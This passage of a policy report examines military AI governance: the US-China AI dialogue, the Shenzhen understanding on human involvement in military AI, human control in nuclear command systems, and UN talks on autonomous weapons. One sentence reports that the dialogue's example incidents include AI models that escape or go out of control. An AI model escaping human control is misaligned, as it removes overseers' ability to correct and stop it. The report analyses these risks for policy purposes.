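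The difference could matter in a written military pledge, although it looks like branding because Trump's officials use "SI" to mean AI in general. A government that had promised to restrain "SI" might later argue that the pledge never covered its ordinary targeting software, since few people would call a program that sorts drone footage superintelligent.

Xi used the visit to call for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him more leeway to approve talks, though Chan considered an AI arms control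 treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The dialogue is part of the trade talks. Its first session took place during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, shortly before the summit, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that it was led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, neither of whom runs a defence ministry. Using an existing channel probably made it easier to start quickly, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. The current trade truce will expire by 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

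The White House had said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Most of the expected agenda was civilian. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese account linked to the state broadcaster, cites someone involved in the talks and describes plans to agree on what counts as a serious risk, settle which incidents each side must report and how fast, and bring in more countries. Its examples of incidents are models that escape or go out of control, not weapons that fire by mistake. Bessent came slightly closer to military matters in a speech on 10 November, when he said he expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

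UDN gives 27 November as the date of the next session, but no public account has yet confirmed that it took place or described any results. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, was still proposing that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The known result of the dialogue is therefore the September agreement to create an incident channel, which left open what counts as an "incident" and who would answer. The design of such hotlines, and the detailed proposals that American and Chinese experts have worked out at Brookings and Tsinghua University, are a separate subject.

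### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI, and presented this as one of the trip's main achievements.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same commitment |
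| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel and a dialogue on "super intelligence" | An incident channel and a dialogue on AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, and no autonomy for "major military actions" (Bessent, in an interview) | The two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xi, in Xinhua's report) |

In one interview, Bessent described the agreement in several ways that differ in meaning. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

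These readings differ widely when applied to the first day of the Iran war, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. If humans must take part in any military decision, a person has to take part in every strike, and also each time a ship's defences fire at an incoming missile, which American policy already lets machines do. If the rule covers only major military actions, the ship's defences are presumably allowed, but someone has to decide whether a single strike on a single building is major. If the rule requires a person only at the launch of a major operation, the president's order to start the war would have satisfied it, and software could have selected and attacked every target after that.

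"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An operator who watches a swarm and can call it off is involved, but under the definition of delegation used here, the swarm makes the decisions.

It isn't certain that Xi agreed to any of these versions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports him saying that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. It presents this as Xi's appeal to both countries rather than an agreement between the leaders, and doesn't mention armed forces. It does list an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", so Xinhua did report agreements when it chose to.

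The United States put nothing in writing either. Just after the meeting, NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the United States had not published its own account. The following week, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

Bessent is a good witness in that he was beside Trump when the meeting opened, but he also had a reason to make the trip sound productive. Trump's description was more modest. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said that he and Xi both thought safety measures would be positive, "at least on a minimal basis". When a reporter asked what that would mean, he said they had not discussed definitions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global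 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he rejected global AI regulation the same day.

The most likely explanation is that the leaders expressed general support for human control and Bessent made it more specific when he retold it. China's silence fits this explanation, because Beijing has called for human control of all relevant weapons since at least its 2025 white paper and would have had good reason to publicize an American president's agreement to such a rule if he had clearly given one. But silence is not a denial, and Chinese officials may have preferred to keep their options open. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

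### Russia and the General Assembly

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi later that day, and the three issued a declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives its four points in full, and none mentions AI. The points concern reform of the United Nations, oil products, the limits of the International Criminal Court, and nuclear war, which the leaders said "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three countries also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

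The omission is a little surprising, because human control of nuclear launch should be one of the easier things for China, Russia and the United States to agree on. China resists limits on warheads partly because it has just over 600, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000. A promise that humans will make the launch decision doesn't depend on those numbers. It would also have filled a small part of the gap left when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

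Russia's position is less clear than China's. The Arms Control Association counts Russia among the states that have spoken in favour of human control over nuclear use. In Shenzhen, Putin said only that the three leaders broadly agreed that some uses of AI needed attention to prevent security threats, according to iDNES.cz, which cites the *New York Times*. Russia has not made a joint promise with the United States like the one China made in Lima.

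In late 2025, the General Assembly had sought a broader commitment from all the nuclear powers. In resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems, it called on nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control. It also asked them to declare in their published policies that systems containing AI would not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. Roughly 115 states voted in favour and fewer than ten against, with more than 40 abstaining. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council voted for the resolution, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

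All five had endorsed human control of the decision to launch in some form, so their votes are very unlikely to have been a rejection of that principle. The resolution's scope probably concerned them more. It covers whole systems of command and communication, including warning and data processing, where the nuclear powers want to use AI, and it would have other countries review what they publish about those systems. The three Western powers could also point to their own pledge from three years earlier. If this interpretation is right, the nuclear powers readily promise human control of the launch decision but are reluctant to accept commitments that cover the supporting systems.

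### What human control covers inside nuclear command

The table compares the three texts whose wording is specific enough to test. "Unclear" means that a government could reasonably argue either way.

| Function | American pledge of 2022 | Lima, 2024 | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack and judging whether it is real | Yes, as "informing" | No | Unclear |
| Planning nuclear targets in advance | Unclear | No | No |
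| Advising a leader during a crisis | Yes, as "informing" | No | No |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Takes a presidential decision for granted |
| Checking and carrying out the order | Yes, as "executing" | Unclear | Yes |
| Conventional strikes on an enemy's NC3 | No | No | No |

A "yes" means that a person has to remain part of that function, though AI may still be used in it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders make nuclear decisions faster and better but must not make those decisions itself. Most Chinese writers on the subject want something similar.

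A calculation with invented numbers shows why the warning stage matters so much. Suppose that on any day of a tense period the chance of a real nuclear attack is 1 in 100,000. Software that reads satellite data detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. When it raises an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9 percent, because false alarms are about 10 times as common as attacks. A leader who reads "99 percent accurate" on a screen could easily take that for the probability of an attack. That would overstate the probability by a factor of 11, and the leader might start a war because of the error, even while keeping full control over the decision, as the Lima statement requires.

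Suppose a ground radar also reports an attack. It too detects 99 percent of real attacks, and it raises a false alarm 1 time in 1,000, for reasons unrelated to the satellites. If both raise the alarm, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 99 percent. This is the logic of the Soviet rule that satellite data alone was not enough. But the improvement depends on the two systems failing independently. If the same software makes the same mistake with both sets of data, two alarms are little better evidence than one.

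Target planning happens years before a crisis. Planners decide which sites to strike and combine them into options, and a leader under attack can realistically choose only from those options. If software drafted them, a mistake in its assumptions could remain until a president needs the plan. Human planners have also left flaws in plans for years. The old Furtherance orders, for example, would have sent American missiles to China in response to a Soviet attack.

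Advice during the crisis is harder to regulate, because advising a leader is hard to distinguish from deciding for them. A program that compares hundreds of possible responses and shows the leader three has already excluded the rest. If it behaves like the models in Kenneth Payne's simulations, the excluded responses could include every concession.

None of the texts rules out conventional strikes on NC3. Some command posts, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American targeting software might rank a missile brigade's communications near the top of its target list because cutting them would protect American ships. If an officer approved the strike, China could lose contact with some of its nuclear missiles and be unable to tell whether the United States meant to disarm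 it. The texts limited to nuclear weapons would not apply, because no nuclear weapon is involved when the strike begins. The Shenzhen formula does cover conventional operations, but it would not prevent the strike, because a human approved it.

Except for Britain's, which refers to political control, the pledges also do not specify which human must be in control. The officers in Perimeter's bunker were human, as were the American commanders whom Eisenhower authorized to fire without him. A country could revive either arrangement without violating the pledge it made in Lima. This omission may be sensible, because a pledge against all pre-delegation would make leaders more vulnerable to decapitation. But people probably take "human control" to mean control by a president, when it could also mean control by a colonel who has lost contact with the capital.

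### Making the promise operational

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human authority over launch will be meaningful only if security agreements turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Some of these safeguards could address the gaps described above.

For missile warning, a government could require two kinds of sensor that send their data through separate software, and an officer who can look at the data behind an alarm. It could also require that any time AI saves go to the leader for deciding. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and assessing the warning and sending an order take 10 minutes each, the leader has 10 minutes to think. Software that halves the assessment time raises this to 15, unless someone uses the extra 5 for something else.

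For advice, staff could mark which parts of a briefing came from software and prepare at least one option without it, including an option to wait. For plans, a person could be required to explain the purpose of each target without referring to the software's score. These rules would be tedious, but they would give officers a specific rule to cite when refusing a superior who wanted to skip a step.

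A government should then test whether the people in the system catch mistakes. It could include false alarms in exercises, without telling crews which alarms are false, and count how many they reject. If a crew rejected only 2 out of 20, human control would be nominal. The exercises should also include realistic simulated attacks, because a crew that rejected all 20 false alarms might be rejecting every alarm.

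Governments could do nearly all of this alone, and some may already be doing it in secret. Doing it jointly is harder because the details that would reassure a rival could also help the rival attack. For example, if the United States learned which two sensors China relies on, it would know which to blind. The two countries could probably still agree on definitions and on a list of functions that need a person, without describing how their own systems perform them.

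The broader Shenzhen understanding needs definitions even more. TechRadar notes that the two governments would have to settle which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He expects fatal mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forces governments to reconsider. He also complained that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Developing them would be a reasonable first task for the dialogue if it ever takes up military questions.

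### Whether the nuclear promise matters

Sceptics can argue that the Lima promise required no concession from either country, because no leader wants to give up the power to start or refuse a nuclear war. The earlier payoff model supports this argument if governments consider an automated launch dangerous enough. There is also no public evidence that either country changed a system because of Lima.

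But if states gave up nothing by making the promise, it is odd that China took two years to match the Western pledge and that none of the five big nuclear powers supported the General Assembly's version. Sceptics can best answer that these states had other reasons for reluctance. China may have disliked negotiating about its nuclear forces with a country that has many more weapons, and all five may have worried that a pledge about launch would lead to rules about warning systems. If so, their reluctance is only weak evidence that they want to automate launch.

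Alternatively, the promise may matter because it corrects a false belief about the rival, but there is little evidence that either side held such a belief. Chinese experts already saw no nuclear-armed state that clearly intended to automate the weapons themselves. American specialists who worried about a new Perimeter were thinking mainly of weaker states. No published survey measured whether officers thought Chinese automation was less likely after Lima than before.

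The correction is probably small too, because a government that planned to automate could make the same promise. Suppose an American planner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China intends to automate its launch orders. He believes China would be 95 percent likely to make the promise if it had no such plan, and 80 percent likely if it did. After the promise, his estimate falls only to about 8.6 percent, whereas a refusal would have raised it to about 31 percent. In this example, the Lima statement helps mainly by ending a refusal that people could have misread. That benefit is smaller if the planner thinks China had other reasons to refuse, as it may well have had before 2024.

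A drop from 10 percent to 8.6 percent would therefore rarely change a decision about nuclear launch. The promise may have more effect within each government than between them, because an American officer who objects to removing people from the launch process can now cite a summit statement and a statute, and a Chinese officer can cite Xi's words.

The Shenzhen understanding has the opposite problem. A believable promise about conventional operations could change behaviour, because more governments may decide how to run those operations based on what they expect a rival to do. But a state would also gain more by breaking such a promise, as with the drone promises that the NSCAI distrusted. A rival would therefore need better evidence than a remark, made in a television interview, that China has not repeated.

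## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have debated limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to develop an international instrument on these weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Many governments in the Geneva talks state their reasons on the record, whereas the American account of the Shenzhen meeting rests on an interview with one official.

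### How one country can block a rule

Governments adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few other weapons, and each party chooses which to join. The Convention has 128 parties. Khaama Press explains that they decide by consensus, so one party can block a proposal that all the others support.

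Consensus is hard to reach even without a determined opponent. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28 percent. At 98 percent each, it would be below 8 percent. Governments don't decide independently, but drafters still have good reason to remove anything that any party dislikes.

A state may block a protocol even though it could let the others adopt it and not join. A likely reason is that other governments judge even the states that stay out by the standard a protocol sets. A state can also slow the talks through procedure, without opposing the substance. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes because it used a shortened format without a general debate.

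### From informal meetings to the experts' report

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties and also works by consensus. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature (United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore write the contents of a treaty without the parties first agreeing that it would be one.

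Support for negotiations was still growing near the end of this mandate. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By September the number was 76, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, or about 55 percent of its members.

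On 4 September, the last day of the experts' final session, diplomats doubted there would be an agreement because the United States and Russia opposed the text (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group adopted its report by consensus that night, but only after deleting a good deal of text. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute to a text that had taken three years to write, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

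### What the agreed elements would prohibit and regulate

The elements follow a two-tier approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The table compares what the experts agreed on with what they left out. It is based on Human Rights Watch's summary and the delegates' descriptions in the transcript.

| Subject | Agreed in September 2026 | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war | Specific bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people |
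| Human role | Control and human judgment are necessary for complying with the law | A person must authorize material changes to a weapon's mission or targets |
| Technical qualities | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects | Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability |
| Scope | The use of weapons under humanitarian law | Design and development, other international law and ethics |
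| Responsibility | Nobody can transfer accountability to a machine | A new legal review after a weapon is modified |

The prohibition would add little, because a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal to use. Brazil objected that the final text omitted even the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The regulations might add more, but they are general. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had praised the draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for capturing much of the group's discussion. After the cuts, it regretted that the report mostly restated general principles instead of specifying what developers and soldiers should do.

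Italy noted that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly" under the agreed text. Russia already counts limits on area and target type as indirect control. On that reading, the elements could require human control of every autonomous weapon and still allow each attack to be delegated to the weapon.

### Weapons, decision support and command systems

The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. Applied to the kinds of systems discussed so far, this wording gives roughly the following results.

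| System | Does the draft description cover it? |
|---|---|
| A drone that searches for vehicles and attacks them by itself | Yes |
| A drone with terminal guidance that attacks a target a pilot has marked | Probably not, because a person selected the target |
| Software that proposes targets for officers to approve | No, because it does not engage them |
| A command network that picks a target and fires a connected missile without approval | Arguably yes, as an integrated combination |
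| A command network that drafts orders for units | No |
| An automated nuclear launch | No, because the Convention deals with conventional weapons |

An instrument based on this description would therefore not cover Lavender or Maven, even if officers approved their proposals in 20 seconds. It would cover command systems only where software and weapon are linked with no human step between them. A military could stay outside the rules by adding an operator who approves everything the software proposes. This limit comes mainly from the talks' focus on weapons from the start and has little to do with Russian or American obstruction.

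The draft description is broader than China's own definition of an unacceptable weapon because it doesn't require that the weapon be impossible to stop. China joined the consensus on the September report, but it is much easier to agree on what the talks are about than on what to ban. States had also disagreed over whether to keep the word "lethal". In September 2025 Austria warned that a poor definition adopted just for consensus could damage the subject "for decades or even centuries", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

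### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. The 2026 conference began in Geneva on 16 November, with the experts' report to consider. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other organizations, called for a mandate to finish a binding protocol within a year.

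Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia seems to have resisted hardest. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russia's objections to the rules of procedure. The same disputes prevented the conference from reviewing how parties were implementing the existing protocols, which review conferences normally do.

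The talks ended after 4 a.m. on the Saturday. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Delegations settled on another word, which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports as "develop" and the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives in English as "elaborate".

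The group of experts will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument for applying humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, and on other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. But a state that refused to "negotiate" in 2026 can refuse a protocol in 2028 under the same consensus rule. The focus on applying existing law also helps states that want the instrument to explain their obligations without adding to them.

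Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. One diplomat told Reuters that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol but that one remained possible. That seems about right, since the objectors gave up little but the result does not rule out a protocol.

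### Votes in the General Assembly

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where large majorities have supported resolutions on autonomous weapons. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on the issue every autumn since 2023. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Anews report on the conference. Earlier resolutions received 164 votes in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, and no more than five states voted against any of them.

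The 163 governments that voted in favour may not all be ready to sign a treaty. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and an "instrument" need not be a treaty. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties only to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations", so a government can vote for it and still oppose a binding protocol when one is proposed. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that the United States voted for the 2023 resolution, while China, Israel and Iran abstained. According to the official UN record, Russia voted against it and said that it was aimed at undermining the experts' work in Geneva.

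### The voluntary track

The United States launched a voluntary alternative in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should review weapons for legality, test systems properly, put senior officials in charge of high-risk uses, train personnel against automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision support, which the CCW draft does not cover. But it isn't legally binding, and nobody checks whether endorsers comply.

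A series of summits on responsible military AI has followed a similar approach, but support has weakened. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, both the United States and China backed a short call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". The blueprint used the broad Western wording, which includes human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted human control over only the decision itself. China may have disliked the broader wording in Seoul or preferred to make the promise directly to the United States.

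The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its principles, and the United States and China did not. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. This may explain some governments' decisions, but it doesn't explain the American change of position very well, because the Seoul and A Coruña texts were both voluntary. A state that signed either one could still have responded to a rival's cheating.

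### Why governments resist binding rules

At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia gave the fullest reasons for opposing new restrictions. Its delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for additional preventive restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. He also claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce the harm of war.

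The American delegate praised the agreed elements but wanted more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practices. India warned against stigmatizing new technologies and said that countries face "different security realities". Israel stressed that the report did not settle the nature of any future instrument.

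None of these four governments argued at that meeting that a rival would cheat. This is weak evidence that they were not worried about cheating, because diplomats seeking consensus have good reason not to accuse each other of planning to break a promise. The NSCAI had argued in 2021 that Russian and Chinese commitments were likely to be empty, but it was an advisory commission, and its reasoning does not establish why the State Department resisted a protocol five years later.

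The drafting record is a better test, because a government worried mainly about cheating should want rules that make cheating easier to detect. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something, would help at least a little. Yet it was one of the qualities deleted from the text in the final round, when Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States insisted on changes. A defender of the deletion could fairly object that cheaters would falsify or hide their records, so the rule would burden only honest states. But that objection would justify asking for stronger verification, which none of the four governments did in September.

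The claim that existing law suffices has a similar weakness. If a rule already binds everyone, repeating it in a new protocol should add little burden. Yet the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects disappeared, even though Brazil regarded it as existing law. States could reasonably fear that courts or critics would read new words as new duties, but this means they want to keep their freedom of action, a motive close to wanting the weapons.

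American votes have also changed faster than the conduct of American rivals. In 2024 the United States supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI, separate from the one on autonomous weapons. In 2025 it voted against a similar resolution, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation objected that the text could lead down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A new president had taken office between the two votes, and his administration's general dislike of international regulation explains the change better than any discovery about what China or Russia would do.

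Ukraine and Russia are at war, and both field increasingly autonomous drones. Ukraine was nevertheless among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the news site LB.ua, citing *The Guardian*. Its position is hard to reconcile with the view that a dangerous rival leaves a state no choice. But Ukraine could expect Russia to block the protocol, so it risked little by supporting it. The same is true of many of the other hundred or so supporters, so fewer would probably keep such a promise in a war.

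On this record, the wish to keep military options open explains the resistance better than an expectation of cheating. The evidence for this is fairly strong for Russia, whose delegate praised the weapons, and weaker for the United States, whose officials could still fear that China would sign a protocol and ignore it. They have less reason to fear this of Russia, which can't secretly break a treaty that it openly refuses to join. A government may also want autonomous weapons because of what its rivals are building, even if it has no opinion about whether those rivals keep their promises.

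### A treaty outside the Convention

States that want binding rules could negotiate them elsewhere and let the objectors stay out. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible forum, where a majority could start negotiations. Countries frustrated by the need for consensus have moved negotiations elsewhere before, producing the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Supporters argue that such a treaty could be stricter than anything Russia would accept and could make the weapons disreputable even for states outside it. It could also discourage companies and allied governments from helping to make or use them.

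In September, Singapore's delegate gave the usual reply that a binding instrument is the gold standard, but that a "premature" one would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons did not join. South Korea and India also warned against splitting the work between forums. Opposition to moving the talks out of the CCW includes supporters of regulation. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, but it cautioned against the move because competing processes could deepen the divisions.

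The earlier payoff example shows how a treaty without the main powers can leave a member worse off. Suppose accidents reduce the member's payoff from delegating by 1.5, and its rival, a non-member, is certain to delegate. Without the treaty, the member would delegate too and get 0.5. If the political penalty for breaking the treaty reduces that payoff by another 0.9, to −0.4, the member keeps the decision with humans and gets 0. The treaty has worked as intended, but it has left the member worse off and its rival better off, which gives the member a reason to withdraw.

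The mine treaty ran into a similar problem in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia, which never joined. Russia's freedom to use mines was reason enough for them to leave, even without any suspicion that it would cheat. An autonomous weapons treaty would face the same pressure wherever a member borders a hostile non-member. It would be more likely to hold in regions such as Latin America, where many governments already support binding rules and a member's likely opponents might also join.

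## Proposals for hotlines, notification and verification

Rivals that can't agree on a treaty can still agree on smaller measures, such as rules for how their ships behave near each other or an emergency telephone line. Some past limits on weapons collapsed soon after a war began, while others lasted for decades between enemies. Understanding why some lasted longer helps in judging which current proposals for military AI might work.

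### Why some limits held

Under the old law of prize, a warship that stopped a merchant ship had to search it and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that submarines in the First World War could obey this law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack. Germany began sinking ships without warning. Governments wrote much the same rule into a treaty in 1930, and the United States abandoned it within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

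The first rules on poison gas failed for a different reason. A declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 banned projectiles designed to spread it. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders, which the declaration did not cover, and both sides were soon firing gas shells despite the ban. In the Second World War the main European armies held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other in battle. Each expected the other to retaliate with gas, and gas masks limited what an attacker could gain. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, against armies that could not respond with gas of their own.

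Neutron bombs kill mainly through radiation and cause less blast damage than comparable nuclear weapons. CNAS describes "apparent tacit restraint" by the United States and the Soviet Union, although no treaty between them covered these weapons. Jimmy Carter postponed production in 1978 after protests in Europe, and Ronald Reagan later had some built but kept them in the United States. Both countries gave up little through this restraint, because they already had thousands of other battlefield nuclear weapons.

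The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement regulated how American and Soviet warships behaved without requiring either country to give up weapons. The ships used to follow each other so closely that they sometimes collided, as the American destroyer *Walker* did with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. The agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming their guns at each other, and gave the two navies ways to tell each other about submarines and ship movements. Naval officers from both countries also met regularly to review recent incidents. The agreement required no inspectors, and a captain could see for himself whether the other ship was breaking a rule.

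These cases suggest four conditions for a limit to last: the line is clear, crossing it brings little military advantage, the victim can reply in kind, and others can check compliance. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that Ronald Reagan's motto "trust but verify" stressed the value of evidence that the other side was complying. The table applies these conditions to the four cases and to a possible rule for drones.

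| Limit | Clear line? | Gain from breaking it | Could the victim reply in kind? | Could others see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize law for submarines | Yes | Very large | Only with submarines and targets of its own | Yes |
| No gas between European armies, 1939–1945 | Yes | Limited by masks | Yes | Yes |
| No neutron bombs in the field | Mostly | Small | Yes | Probably, in time |
| Incidents at Sea | Yes, for most rules | Small | Yes | Yes, at once |
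| A person approves each drone attack | Not yet | Large where there is jamming | Yes | Rarely |

The submarine rule was clear and its breaches were obvious, but it was too burdensome to follow. A rule on approving drone attacks could also be too burdensome because of jamming, which negotiators can do little about. It would be hard to define and check as well, though negotiators can work on those problems.

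Most current proposals would not set enforceable or verifiable limits on military AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the official US-Chinese dialogue and incident channel would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power, and have no means of enforcement or verification. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. A state loses little by trying such a measure with a dishonest partner, but it can't expect the measure to stop a partner that wants an advantage.

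### An agreement on incidents with autonomous systems

CNAS suggests a modern version of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous drones operating near another country's forces. Members would accept rules for how these drones behave, share information about deployments in disputed areas and discuss incidents through military channels. This would address the assumption that a government ordered whatever its drone does. If a Chinese drone boat swerves towards an American destroyer, the captain has to guess whether Beijing ordered the move as a signal or the software failed. If the two countries had agreed on a minimum distance and an officer to call about breaches, the captain would have a reason to ask before reacting.

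The proposal avoids much of the difficulty of inspecting software, because nearby forces can see what a drone does even if they can't see its code. CNAS adds that the best rules are those a state would hurt itself by breaking. An army that kills enemies who surrender, for example, gives the rest a reason to fight to the end. CNAS also considers a "shoot-second posture" for autonomous ships and aircraft, which would fire back but never fire first. If every navy adopted this and the software never erred, no drone would start a fight.

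Under a shoot-second rule, a drone could still fire first if its software wrongly concluded that it was under attack. Suppose two navies' drones meet 500 times a year, and each drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance per meeting of wrongly concluding that the other has fired. About once in ten years, one of them will open fire by mistake and the other will correctly fire back. With 5,000 meetings a year, this will happen about once a year. The rule could therefore be dangerous for large fleets even if it looks safe for a few experimental boats.

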